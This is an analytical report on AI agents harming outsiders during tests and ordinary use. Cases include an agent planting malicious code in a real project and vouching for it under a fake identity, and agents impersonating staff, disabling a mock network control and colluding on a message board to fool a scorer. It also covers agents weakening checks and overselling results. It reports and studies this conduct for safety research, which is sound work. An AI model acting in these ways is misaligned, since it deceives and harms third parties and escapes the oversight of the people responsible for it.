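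The agents were working on a cyber range, a simulated computer network that AISI uses to measure how well a model can carry out a break-in. Their task was to solve a security challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data. To compare a new range with an existing one, AISI carried out 122 runs across the two, using seven models. It gave the agents access to the open internet so that they could download tools.

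In 10 of the 122 runs, or 8.2%, an agent took action against real people or organisations outside the test. AISI counted 19 such actions.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the 19 actions were part of one effort by a single agent running on Mythos 5. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) reports that the effort lasted 34 hours. The agent searched the internet for anything connected with the exercise and found a software project whose name happened to match one of the keywords. The project had nothing to do with AISI, but the agent planned to hide malicious code in it, on the mistaken assumption that a machine inside the range would install the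 altered version.

The project was open-source, so anyone could read its code and propose changes, and a maintainer decided which to accept. The agent researched the project's maintainers and submitted its code. A bystander warned publicly that the code was malicious. The agent denied this, edited its earlier activity to look harmless and used a second false identity to vouch for the code. The first identity then thanked the second for its independent check. The agent also sent messages and files to real people under invented names. The maintainer rejected the change.

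If the maintainer had accepted the code, it would have reached everyone working on the project and everyone who later downloaded the finished program. AISI found no evidence of real harm but admits that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that this depended on people being vigilant. The member of the public who opened the suspicious code did so on an isolated system built for the purpose, which helped.

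#### How far to trust the percentages

The table doesn't establish that Mythos 5 is seven times as likely as GPT-5.6 Sol to overstep. The Hacker News warns against comparing the 17 actions with the 2, because AISI doesn't present the split as a comparison between the models or establish that it tested them under matching conditions. Dividing by the number of runs makes the comparison slightly fairer, but it doesn't make the conditions match. The 44 clean runs also don't show that the other five models are safe. Even if all 44 runs were alike, a true rate of nearly 7% would produce no overstepping in 44 runs one time in twenty.

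The runs weren't independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing the accounts it had created. Later agents found and used these. Some of the ten runs may therefore have gone wrong because an earlier one had, which would be a correlated failure.

AISI had also made some tasks harder than it intended. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe, wrongly, that it could only succeed by going outside the task's limits. AISI thinks that near-impossible tasks push models towards more transgressive solutions. But it saw the same behaviour in some runs where the agent had everything it needed to solve the task as intended, so the mistake can't be the whole explanation.

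#### What the switched-off safeguards mean for ordinary use

AISI had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, filters that block a model from helping with an attack. Ordinary customers can't do this, but AISI does it with the developers' agreement to measure what a model can do without them. Mythos 5 is also a restricted model, which Anthropic sells for security work. One of the filters might well have blocked the malicious code before the agent could submit it. Nobody can tell from these runs how much difference the filters would have made, because AISI kept them off throughout.

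Still, the result matters for ordinary use. The filters are separate from the training meant to make a model behave acceptably, and that training remained in place. AISI hadn't told the agents to leave real people alone, because it wasn't clear that models with this training needed the instruction. A filter that looks for attacks may also miss much of what the agent did. For example, a message from an invented user saying he checked some code and found it fine looks much like a real one. Anyone who runs a downloaded model on their own computer also runs it without the developer's filters, although downloadable models may be less capable.

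AISI can't yet say when the agent understood that it was acting on the real world, or how far it believed the episode was fiction. This matters because an agent that mistakes real people for characters in an exercise might behave better once corrected. But Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) reports that Anthropic, in its own review, found it "very difficult to shift Mythos 5 away from the attack once it began", even after telling the model that it was on the wrong path and dealing with real developers. Anthropic says its own newer models are less prone to this.

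#### Three days to notice and an hour to stop

The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July and the alert came on 28 July, so detection took up to three days. Unlike at Knight Capital, nearly all of that time passed before anyone who could stop the agents knew of a problem. AISI's general security monitoring caught the data transfers. AISI had no system for watching the evaluation as it ran, and is now building one. The bystander on the software project noticed before AISI, but could only warn people.

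Accountability worked fairly well afterwards. AISI kept full records, identified itself and published an account of its own mistakes. It worked with GitHub, the site that hosts the software project, to remove what the agent had left behind and to inform the users it had dealt with. Those users had been arguing with invented people, and a less open deployer could have chosen not to tell them. Some of the account still depends on AISI's word. AISI plans an independent review by METR, and according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, it declined the magazine's interview requests.

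### Forty agents and an impossible task

AISI's filters were off, and its agents were supposed to be hacking. An experiment in October 2026 suggests that a publicly available model may also misbehave when given an ordinary task. Trajectory Labs, an AI safety research company, tested whether agents would resort to unauthorised methods when their task was impossible. It left the model's built-in safeguards on and asked the agents for the official answers to problems from FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics questions run by the research organisation Epoch AI. The problems, of which there were ten according to Punto Informatico's *Agenti Gemini 4 Argon possono aggirare le restrizioni*, didn't exist. The instructions repeatedly told the agents never to stop or give up.

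#### What Epoch saw

On 20 October, about 40 agents began searching Epoch's website for administrators' passwords and for the private records of FrontierMath evaluations. Epoch's staff noticed the traffic and opened what they called an agent hotline, where the agents could write to them directly. The hotline gave staff a better idea of what the agents were looking for.

According to TecnoAndroid's *Gemini*, within three hours the agents had sent 487 messages and made 36,411 requests to a single endpoint, an address for automated requests that Epoch had planted as a decoy. In some messages the agents used the names of real Epoch employees, and in others they posed as engineers or auditors who needed the data. A message arrived every 22 seconds on average, too quickly for one person to read each carefully, let alone check who had sent it. Epoch's later investigation also found an attempt to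 attack the site's database and more than 200 attempts to open the evaluation records.

The number of requests is startling, at about 300 an hour for each agent, but it doesn't measure harm. Epoch had put the decoy there for agents to find, and a program can easily keep repeating requests that fail. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* reports that the agents accessed no private data. Epoch's staff still had to deal with the attack and then investigate it. AISI's 19 actions probably came closer to doing serious damage than all 36,411 requests, because one of those actions needed only a single tired maintainer to approve it.

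The number of agents is uncertain. Most accounts say that about 40 probed the site, but Punto Informatico says that the researchers used 80, which may include agents from other rounds. Which model the agents ran on is even less certain. Trajectory Labs says that it was Gemini 4 Argon, which Google had released a week earlier, but Epoch hasn't independently verified this. A site's operator can count requests and read messages, but these aren't good evidence of which model produced them.

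#### What the testers found out, and when

Epoch noticed the attack while the agents were still working. Trajectory Labs, which could have switched them off, found out afterwards by reading transcripts of what the agents had done, and told Epoch the next morning. The guesthouses in the Lisbon example were in the same position as Epoch, but Epoch had technical staff who recognised what was happening and could set up a decoy within hours. A small business would more likely have had a slow website without knowing the cause.

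The company says, correctly, that it never told the agents to break into anything or impersonate anyone, but it gave them a goal they couldn't reach honestly and forbade them to give up. It has since admitted that it should have asked Epoch first and, according to IT之家's *谷歌 Gemini 4 Argon 安全测试失控*, that it relied too heavily on the model's built-in safeguards without adding any of its own. For accountability this is close to the best case, since the company had complete records, came forward within a day and accepted the blame. Google also heard about the incident, but Punto Informatico couldn't establish whether Google had strengthened the model's protections.

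#### The later rounds

The two organisations agreed to continue on a local copy of the website. On 23 October, some agents identified the site as a copy and got past a series of restrictions to reach the real one again. The agents had also set up a shared message board, much as Redwood Research found in its investigation of the July attack on Hugging Face. On a deliberately vulnerable copy of the site, one agent posted a method of getting in, and another used it to obtain login details. The logistic equation describes this kind of spread of a discovery through a fleet, but one recorded case is too little to estimate the rate.

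From 26 October, Epoch agreed to further tests, knowing that the agents would have internet access. The agents made more than 65,000 requests to its endpoint and impersonated staff again. The same behaviour had been an attack six days earlier, but was now a research result because Epoch had consented.

Finally, Trajectory Labs put agents in environments with no internet connection. A mock control appeared to block network access, and the agents disabled it in all three completed runs. Because there were only three such runs and the control was fake, the result is weak evidence of how well real isolation would hold up. But it suggests that the behaviour didn't depend on anything specific to Epoch's website.

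Geekweek's *Niewinny asystent?* reports that the company suspended all its safety tests on 2 November, thirteen days after the first incident. It had tried to repair the set-up in the meantime, but the repairs were inadequate. Roughly the same thing happened to Knight's engineers, although here the owner of the affected site had agreed to carry on. Trajectory Labs now recommends fully isolated environments for such tests, even when the model is already on sale and the task is unrelated to security. It is also drafting safety standards, because the industry has no common ones for these experiments.

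Giving an agent an impossible task and ordering it never to give up may be less contrived than it sounds. AISI created something similar by accident when it got its instructions wrong, and people ask agents for files that no longer exist or bargains that nobody offers, though probably few of them add a repeated command never to stop. Trajectory's results don't show how much of the behaviour that command caused. A test with the same task and a milder instruction would be a useful next step.

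### Simulated harm

Researchers can avoid endangering outsiders by simulating the outside world. In *ANCHOR*, Song and Qi (2026) tested whether agents would help a determined criminal, which nobody could ethically try on real victims. They used language models to pick out crimes that a computer would have helped with from 5,770 US court opinions in criminal cases, and to rewrite them as tasks that someone might give to an agent. After further checks, 836 tasks remained, and they kept 300 for the evaluation.

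They then trained a model to play the criminal. This model gives an agent one of the tasks, breaks the work into pieces and tries again in a different way whenever the agent refuses. The agent appears to have email, a browser, a database and other tools, but a language model invents the results. If the agent emails a victim, nothing is sent, and the simulating model writes a plausible reply. Other models read the record of the session, note whether the agent refused, and score the harm and the risk of catastrophe from 0 to 100.

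The eight models in the evaluation often refused direct requests, but all of them gave in to the persistent criminal, with harm and risk scores ranging from 65.3 to 82.8. Most sessions reached what Song and Qi class as a scalable catastrophic risk, a score of 40 to 55 that represents projected losses of hundreds of millions to billions of dollars. The agents also tended to build things the user had not asked for, such as systems for laundering money.

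The finding about refusals is much stronger than the dollar figures. The experiment shows directly whether an agent refuses or complies, and the agents complied. A loss, however, depends on what happens after the agent acts. A real fraud needs a victim who believes the email, a bank that lets the payment through and a criminal who manages to keep the money. In the simulation, one model makes up the responses of the victim and the bank, and a second estimates the damage from the transcript. Nobody has compared these scores with losses from actual crimes, so there's no reason to think a session scoring 80 would do twice the damage of one scoring 40, or any damage at all.

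AISI's main case shows how much a judge's score can differ from the actual harm. A judge that read the transcript up to the point where the agent submitted its code would have had good reason to give a high score, because the software had real users, the code was malicious and the agent was lying fluently to protect it. As far as anyone knows, the code did no damage, because a bystander spoke up and a maintainer rejected it. A simulation can include a sceptical maintainer only if the simulating model happens to invent one. A simulation could also understate harm, because an invented website can't suffer the kind of unexpected knock-on failure that grounded flights in 2024.

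ANCHOR also raises a different question about accountability from the work at AISI and Trajectory Labs, where nobody wanted the harm. In ANCHOR, a criminal instructs the agent, and he is the obvious person to hold responsible, even if the agent builds more than he asked for.

### From an experiment to a rate

These experiments show that certain behaviour occurs under certain conditions. That settles some arguments. After July 2026 nobody can maintain that agents would never invent people to deceive a stranger unless somebody told them to. But a deployer with a thousand agents needs to know how often it will happen, and for that the conditions matter as much as the behaviour. The chance that a task in ordinary use goes wrong is

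P(harm) = the sum, over all conditions, of P(condition) × P(harm given that condition)

An experiment can estimate the second factor for the conditions that it creates. It has nothing to say about the first. Suppose that agents overstep in 8% of the tasks that they find impossible, and that a fleet of 1,000 agents does ten tasks each a day. If one task in a hundred is impossible, the fleet will overstep eight times a day. If it's one in 100,000, the fleet will overstep about once in four months. The experimental result is the same in both cases. (The 8% is only for illustration, although it happens to be close to AISI's share of runs.)

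Even the second factor is uncertain. Testers deliberately look for failures, which pushes their figures up, while a hundred runs will usually miss a rare failure. An agent may also behave differently if it thinks it is being tested, and AISI couldn't tell whether its agent did. AISI says it can't yet estimate how likely such behaviour is in other contexts. More experiments could narrow down the causes, especially if they changed one condition at a time, such as the filters or the order never to give up. Only records of agents' ordinary use can show how often they meet those conditions.

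## Agents in ordinary use: measurements and reported cases

The companies that sell models or run agents hold most records of ordinary use. Outside researchers have to work from public records, the largest of which covers the software that gives agents their tools.

### What agents have the tools to do

*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) counts tools rather than agents, because an agent's tools limit what it can do. An agent without an email tool can write an insulting message but can't send it. The tools counted all follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to other software. A programmer who wants agents to use a calendar, for example, publishes a small program called an MCP server, which might offer one tool for reading the calendar and another for adding an appointment.

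Stein, of the UK's AI Security Institute and Oxford University, searched the code-hosting site GitHub and a registry of MCP servers and found 73,338 possible MCP servers published between November 2024 and February 2026. Many were duplicates, documentation or projects that no GitHub user had marked as a favourite, and removing these left 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools. A language model sorted the tools by what they let an agent do. Fourteen experts checked 100 tools each and agreed with the model 81% of the time.

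| Type of tool | Example | Share of tools | Share of downloads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception (reads data) | Searching the internet | 51% | 32% |
| Reasoning (analyses data) | Running a calculation | 13% | 3% |
| Action (changes something) | Sending an email, paying, clicking in a browser | 36% | 65% |

Action tools make up about a third of available tools but nearly two thirds of downloads, up from 27% in November 2024. Most of the increase came from general-purpose tools that let an agent operate a browser or a whole computer, and these are hard to govern. A tool that transfers cryptocurrency has an obvious risk, and a deployer can decide whether to allow it. But a browser can download either a file the user needs or malware, so allowing an agent to use one does little to limit what the agent does with it.

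Downloads are only a rough guide to use. After one download, an agent may call a tool ten thousand times or never. Stein had download figures for 3,854 of the servers and counted each installation as one use of every tool on the server. If somebody installs a server with thirty action tools because they need one of them, the other twenty-nine count too. Software development accounts for about 90% of server downloads, and Stein warns that the data may mostly show what programmers are trying out. I trust the direction of the trend more than the 65% figure.

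The number of servers that can make payments rose 34-fold, from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026, roughly in line with the 36-fold growth in tools of all kinds over the same period.

Stein also considers structural risks, which arise when large numbers of agents replace people at once. Financial agents might all withdraw money at the same moment and cause a bank run, or agents that make phone calls might overwhelm an emergency line. Stein calls such risks "mostly theoretical" and says they have not yet materialised. By the time of the study, however, agents in ordinary use had already made individual mistakes that deleted live databases and exposed the records of hundreds of thousands of patients.

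Stein's data end five months before the attack on Hugging Face, in which hundreds of agents did act together. But that attack came out of a test, and the judgment still seems right for ordinary use. The outages of November 2026 are the obvious possible counterexample, but they appear to have had other causes.

### How long agents run and how often people approve

Unlike a count of tools, Anthropic's study of agent autonomy gives some evidence of whether anyone is watching, because the company can follow a Claude Code session from start to finish. The study measured how long each turn lasted, from when the agent started working until it finished, asked a question or the user interrupted it. The 45-minute turns that Anthropic reported for early 2026 were among the longest 0.1% of turns. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and had hardly changed in months.

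So the typical user gave the agent a small job and was probably still at the keyboard when it ended. But these figures cover only interactive sessions, in which a person exchanges messages with the agent. They exclude agents that start on a schedule overnight, with nobody supervising them.

People supervise Claude Code differently as they gain experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking every step to watching for trouble. That is plausible, though interruptions aren't necessarily about safety. The most common reason was to supply missing technical information or a correction (32%), and another 17% of interruptions came from users who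 found the agent slow, stuck or excessive.

All this predates Anthropic's switch to automated checks, so the share of sessions without manual approval is presumably higher now. Anthropic later analysed about 400,000 sessions up to April 2026 and put average use of Claude Code at 20 hours a week per user. Companies that build their own agents seem to be more cautious. Stein cites a survey in which 68% of deployers limited how long their agents ran alone, typically to ten steps or fewer before a person intervened.

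Anthropic also sampled nearly a million actions by agents that its customers had built on its models. About 80% appeared to come from agents with some kind of safeguard, 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. These figures are uncertain because Claude judged each action on its own, and Anthropic couldn't see whether a person reviewed the result later or whether a financial trade was real or part of a test. Humans appeared to be involved in 67% of actions on the most complex tasks, compared with 87% on the simplest.

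If 0.8% of actions are irreversible, one agent taking 60 actions an hour would take an irreversible one about every two hours. The fleet of 1,000 such agents from the earlier example would take 480 an hour. Nearly all of these might be harmless emails, but nobody could undo any that caused harm.

### Agents in web traffic

The usual figures for automated traffic come from companies that sell protection against it. *terms.txt* (2026), a proposal for websites to set terms for agents and charge them, compares two of these figures. Imperva counted every request to its customers, including requests from one program to another, and put the automated share above 53% in 2025. Cloudflare counted only requests for web pages and put the share at 57.5% in June 2026. Both figures include AI agents and other programs, such as the crawlers that copy pages for search engines, without separating them.

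Cloudflare introduced a category for agents in 2025. It accounted for 1.7% of AI bot activity, according to *Dream machine* (2026), an essay on the creative economy. AI bots are only part of automated traffic, which is about half of all web traffic, so the agents that Cloudflare recognised must have made up less than 1% of web traffic that year. Cloudflare may have missed many others that passed for people.

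An academic study, *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026), avoids the commercial interest. Its researchers learned to recognise a number of web agents by their technical traits, then recorded uninvited visitors to their test sites between January and May 2026. The visitors were scrapers, crawlers for search engines and AI companies, and security scanners. None clearly matched the agents. The researchers had expected this, and it doesn't show that agents are rare elsewhere, because people send them to sites with something to buy or read, and hardly anyone would send one to an unknown test site.

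Together these figures show that agents did not make up most of the web's traffic as of 2025. They don't give N, the number of agents at work, or how fast it is growing.

### Moltbook

On 28 January 2026, a forum called Moltbook opened for AI agents. People could read it but were not supposed to post. More than 150,000 agents had registered within 72 hours, and by the end of the month they were producing nearly 43,000 posts a day. Some posts announced a religion based on crustaceans, and others declared humanity obsolete. People around the world shared screenshots as evidence that machines had developed their own society.

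Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to find out how much of this the agents had done by themselves. Most of the agents ran on OpenClaw, free software that wakes an agent at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more, to see whether there is anything to do. An agent left alone should therefore post at fairly even intervals. If its owner keeps telling it to post something, the intervals should be uneven. Li measured the unevenness with the coefficient of variation:

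CoV = standard deviation of the gaps between posts ÷ average gap

Suppose an agent's posts are 4, 3.5, 4.5 and 4 hours apart. The average gap is 4 hours and the standard deviation is under half an hour, so the coefficient of variation (CoV), the standard deviation divided by the average, is about 0.1. Another agent posts three times within an hour of its first post and then not again until the next morning. Its CoV is well over 1. Li classed agents below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as under human influence.

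The data covered 55,932 agents over fourteen days, but only 9,838 had posted at least five times, the minimum for the calculation. Li classified 15.3% of these as autonomous, 54.8% as human-influenced and 29.9% as unclear. Li also traced six of the phenomena that had made headlines, and none began with a clearly autonomous agent.

A security failure took Moltbook offline for about 44 hours, and every owner then had to reconnect their agent by hand, which provided a test of the method. Among the agents that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing. Li takes this as confirmation, since people directing their agents closely would be the first to notice the outage. It is fairly good evidence that irregular agents had attentive owners, but not that the owners told them what to write.

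The timing could also have other explanations. An agent might post irregularly because it found more to respond to on some days, and a person could write every word and have a program publish it on schedule. Five posts also give only four gaps to judge by. Li found no relationship between timing and signs of human influence in the text, such as advertising. Li concludes that the two measures capture different kinds of influence, but the result would look the same if one of them didn't capture influence at all. I treat the 15.3% as a rough indication that clearly autonomous agents were a minority among frequent posters.

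The ownership figures are more reliable because they came from Moltbook's own database, which the security company Wiz found unprotected. The site claimed 1.5 million agents, which belonged to about 17,000 human accounts, an average of 88 each. A person could register any number of agents with a short program. Four accounts that acted within a second of one another wrote about 32% of all comments. After the site intervened, their share fell to 0.5%.

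The worst flaw for accountability was that an outsider could post as any agent on Moltbook. An investigator who traced a threatening post to an agent, and then to the agent's owner, might have accused someone who had nothing to do with it. The harm on Moltbook was mostly confusion, but the same software was already in use on sites where people were trying to do practical work.

### The attack on a Matplotlib maintainer

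Volunteers maintain Matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts, and one of them, Scott Shambaugh, reviews proposed changes. In February 2026, an account named MJ Rathbun proposed a small speed improvement. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, thought the proposal was clearly the work of an AI, and the account turned out to belong to an OpenClaw agent. The project requires a human to take part in new contributions, and it had set this task aside for beginners to learn on. Shambaugh turned the proposal down.

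The agent answered Shambaugh with a link to an article it had published about him. According to 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*, the agent's article accused him of prejudice and "gatekeeping" and claimed he had decided AI agents "aren't welcome contributors". Shambaugh reports in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that about a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side, usually where people had read the agent's article rather than the discussion it was about.

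At first nobody knew who was running the agent. Some days later the operator came forward anonymously and called it a social experiment to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* describes the set-up as an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts. This protected the operator's personal data but not Shambaugh, because the agent could still publish on the open internet.

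In brief instructions that Shambaugh published, the operator told the agent to find and fix errors in scientific software, blog about its work and manage its own schedule. When the agent reported that somebody had commented on a proposal, the operator usually answered "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before it appeared, but no one can check this. Shambaugh put the chance that a human was posing as the agent at 5%, according to Slashdot, and thought it most likely that the file describing the agent's personality had made it combative. OpenClaw agents can edit that file themselves, as could the agents in Shapira and colleagues' experiment, so the file wouldn't show whether the operator or the agent had written the text that provoked the attack.

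Shambaugh argues that it makes little difference whether a person ordered the article, since targeted harassment is now easy to carry out and hard to trace either way. That is true for the victim, but as one of his readers objected, whether someone ordered an attack or failed to prevent it matters a great deal in deciding who is to blame. How the law treats that difference is a separate question.

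The agent needed no one's approval and published its article a few days at most after making the proposal. Shambaugh knew at once but couldn't shut the agent down, and the operator, who could, left it running for another six days. Here too, most of the time in which somebody could have acted came after people knew there was a problem. No company could see everything the agent did, because the operator switched between models from several providers.

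The news site Ars Technica covered the affair in an article with quotations attributed to Shambaugh that an AI tool had made up. Ars Technica has a name and editors, and it withdrew the article and admitted the error. The agent's operator confessed but never gave a name, which left an almost complete accountability gap because nobody outside could make them explain or repair anything.

Shambaugh warns that one person with a hundred agents could do this to thousands of people. Labour would certainly not be an obstacle, since the operator's messages were mostly a few words long. It is less clear whether the harm would grow in proportion. This article drew attention partly because it was the first of its kind. The hundredth might attract few readers, though it would still turn up when an employer searched for the victim's name.

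### The security incident at Meta

In March 2026, an engineer at Meta asked a technical question on an internal forum. A colleague had an AI agent analyse the question, and the agent posted an answer without the colleague's permission. An employee followed the advice, which was wrong, and for about two hours a large amount of company and user data was visible to engineers who were not authorised to see it. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating, according to ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*.

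Meta confirmed the incident to The Guardian (2026) but said that "no user data was mishandled" and that a human could have given bad advice too. Meta has a point, since the agent only posted a message and a person did the rest. In Stein's terms, the most dangerous tool the agent needed was one for writing on a forum. The part attributable to the agent is that it posted without approval. If the colleague had read the answer before it was posted, somebody might have noticed the mistake, or at least the reader would have had a person to ask.

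The case suggests that having a human in the loop isn't enough to make an agent safe. One person asked the question, another ran the agent, and an employee, who may have been the person who asked, acted on the agent's advice. None of them caught the mistake, and the employee had the access that the agent lacked.

Tracing the cause was easy by comparison, because everything happened inside one company, Meta. Outsiders know much less. Nearly all the public details come from one report in The Information, and the AI Incident Database still describes the event as alleged in its entry, *Incident 1471*. The users whose data was exposed have only Meta's assurance that nobody misused it.

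### The 2025 espionage campaign

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believes to be linked to the Chinese state had used Claude Code to spy on organisations. This harm was deliberate, unlike the harm in the Matplotlib and Meta cases, which nobody intended as far as anyone can tell. The group had got past the model's restrictions. People chose about thirty targets, and the agent did most of the remaining work. The AI Incident Database's *AI agent systems* gives the automated share of the work as 80–90%.

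This is the best available case for comparing an agent with a person, because espionage of this kind used to take skilled people at every step. If agents do 80% of the work, each person has to do only a fifth as much per target, and the same staff can handle five times as many targets. At 90% it is ten times as many. If a share a of the work is automated, the multiplier is

1 ÷ (1 − a)

The ratio of total work to human work rises steeply as the agent's share of the work approaches 100%. If that share went from 90% to 99%, the ratio would rise from ten to a hundred, although the agent would be doing only a tenth more work.

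The calculation assumes that a shortage of human labour limited the group and that the agent worked as well as the people it replaced. Neither assumption is certain. A group with plenty of staff might gain little, and an agent that produces poor results leaves people with extra checking. The 80–90% is also Anthropic's estimate of its own product's part in a crime, and nobody else had the records to reproduce it. Still, a fivefold or tenfold gain is much smaller than the 6,000-fold difference between one clerk and a thousand agents, because the group was still limited by the people who chose the targets.

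Anthropic could investigate because the group relied on Claude Code, which Anthropic runs and can monitor. The Matplotlib operator was an amateur with no apparent wish to hide a crime, but was harder for any one company to see. Anthropic identified a group rather than a named person, and a state that sponsors such a group is unlikely to make it explain its actions. Anthropic therefore got quite far in tracing who was responsible, but this did not lead to anyone being held accountable.

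### Why a list of incidents is not a rate

Three cases are too few to generalise from, and several organisations keep longer lists. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 incidents in which an agent took steps clearly against its user's intention. METR began the collection for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR scores each incident for deception and for overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond what it was supposed to do).

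Eighteen of the incidents come from METR's own evaluations, where it picked the most interesting from more than 100 solutions it judged to be cheating. Another 24 come from public documents, 21 from Anthropic's reports on its own models and three from an OpenAI blog post. METR believes most of these 24 happened in real use. Companies gave METR the remaining two anonymously.

Twenty-five incidents involved both overreach and deception, and in five the agent's steps might have fooled a user who looked closely. None of the agents effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence in its logs. METR infers that routine monitoring could have caught all 44. But the collection includes only incidents that somebody caught, so it would not include an agent that had erased its traces. METR says it can't rule out much worse incidents that companies missed or kept to themselves.

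The collection also isn't a list of harms to third parties. The espionage campaign wouldn't belong in it, because the agent did what its users wanted. The attack on Shambaugh arguably wouldn't either, because the agent that wrote it had been told to respond as it liked. Some of METR's incidents were only cheating on a test and hurt nobody.

Suppose someone did compile a list of harmful actions in ordinary use. The number on it would be

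reported incidents = H × d × s

where H is the true number of harmful actions, d is the chance that somebody notices one, and s is the chance that a noticed one gets published and reaches the list. If d and s are both one half, 44 reports stand for 176 harmful actions. If somebody notices one in ten and publishes one in twenty of those, they stand for 8,800. Nobody knows d or s, and both differ between companies. Almost half of METR's incidents come from Anthropic's reports, which may say more about how much Anthropic publishes than about how its models behave. A company that published nothing would look perfect.

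Even a complete list of cases would not be enough to turn H into p, the chance of harm per action. That requires dividing by the total number of actions, including the uneventful ones that nobody writes about. METR does conclude broadly in its *Progress Report* (2026) that agents facing hard tasks "routinely" deceived or overreached in order to finish or seem to finish, but it drew on its own evaluations and inside information from the companies as well as the list. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done something egregious to gain long-term power.

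*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined 8,600 real sessions with programming agents, drawn from a public dataset and the researchers' own work. One language model read every transcript, and a second challenged each serious finding. In the public dataset, 1.9% of sessions contained a severe case of an agent weakening the checks on its work without permission, and 1.8% contained a severe case of an agent overselling its results. In one session, an agent ran a planning interview in which every answer came back empty, so it made up sixteen decisions for the user and recorded them as settled.

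A fleet of 1,000 agents with ten such sessions a day each would produce about 190 severe cases of weakened checks daily. But "severe" covers blatant misconduct as well as serious consequences, so many of those cases would do little damage. The sessions are all programming sessions that people agreed to share, and language models judged them.

The people misled in these sessions were nearly always the agent's own users, who could read the transcript and complain. Harm to strangers would be much harder to measure from transcripts, because a transcript records that an agent sent a message but not what happened to the recipient afterward, and the recipient usually doesn't have the transcript.

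## Breaches during laboratory tests: what investigators with inside access found

Hugging Face, whose website hosts AI models and datasets for others to use, had logs of what the agents did when they breached it in July 2026. OpenAI, which was running the agents, had transcripts of their actions and of the reasoning they wrote along the way. It let three outside researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, read many of these transcripts. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is their account. OpenAI published its own technical report at the same time.

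### The impossible tasks

OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a test with 898 tasks, to measure how well its models could attack software. In each task, an agent gets a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve secret data, called a flag. The agents worked in sandboxes that were supposed to keep them off the internet and apart from one another. From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, some with budgets large enough to run for days.

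Many of the tasks had no solution (Wijk and colleagues estimate 30–40%), because some flaws can't be used to get data out of a program. The 198 tasks (22%) that OpenAI has never seen a model solve made up 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another. A task in this group was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that a model had solved.

As in the tests at AISI and Trajectory Labs, agents that couldn't do their task as intended looked for another way to pass. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to do this when the task was harder and when they were allowed more reasoning.

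Training had probably encouraged the habit. When OpenAI reviewed its training runs, it found an agent that had been told to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent got hold of the original, copied it and received a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. In one training run for the model that did most of the damage, agents probed systems outside their task more often as training went on.

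### From separate runs to a joint effort

The agents' isolation from one another failed first. On the evening of 8 July, an agent with an impossible task posted a request for ideas where other agents could read it. This became the main message board. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

If the news had spread only from agent to agent, reaching 53 agents in three hours would mean that the number doubled about every half hour, slightly faster than in the earlier logistic equation example, where each agent told one other per hour. At that pace, nearly 3,000 agents would have been posting after six hours, but the actual number was 76. Most agents had tasks they could work on, so they had no reason to look for such a board. Many more joined when OpenAI launched further batches on 10 and 11 July. In the equation, this amounts to raising K, the number of agents that could ever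 be reached. About 1,200 agents eventually used the board, at most 6% of those launched if "tens of thousands" means 20,000 or more.

Within hours, agents on the board had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task, and submitting it would have been enough to pass. But they had read the research paper about ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would check their transcripts and fail any agent that hadn't used the intended flaw. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to fool this scorer, though Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI ran no such check. This failure was also correlated, because the agents had passed the mistaken belief to one another.

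#### How agents handed over their work

About ten hours after the first message, a new agent appeared on the board. It had the same task as the agent that had started the board, and a much larger budget. The older agent posted a compressed file of its notes, and the new agent read them and took over the research without repeating what the older agent had tried.

The newcomer then began giving out jobs. While it was active, it wrote about a tenth of all the assignments on the board, and the agents that accepted them often passed parts on to others. Wijk and colleagues picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that could be traced to the newcomer. Stopping the agent that started the board would have achieved little after the first night, because its notes and its project had already moved elsewhere.

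Some experiments were likely to ruin an agent's chance of completing its own task. Recruiters looked for agents with little budget left and pressed them to volunteer, since the results would help everyone else. This let the group learn things that no single agent could. For example, an agent shuts down once it submits its answer, so it cannot see how the scorer handles the submission. Several agents left behind small programs that reported this to the board after the agents had shut down.

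The agents also made rules for working together. An agent could veto a plan or ask the others to hold off, although one agent once allowed only about 40 seconds for objections before going ahead. After an agent accidentally posted under another's name, some began signing their messages cryptographically so that readers could check who wrote them. Hugging Face had no comparable way of telling whose agents were on its servers.

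#### How the group turned on Hugging Face

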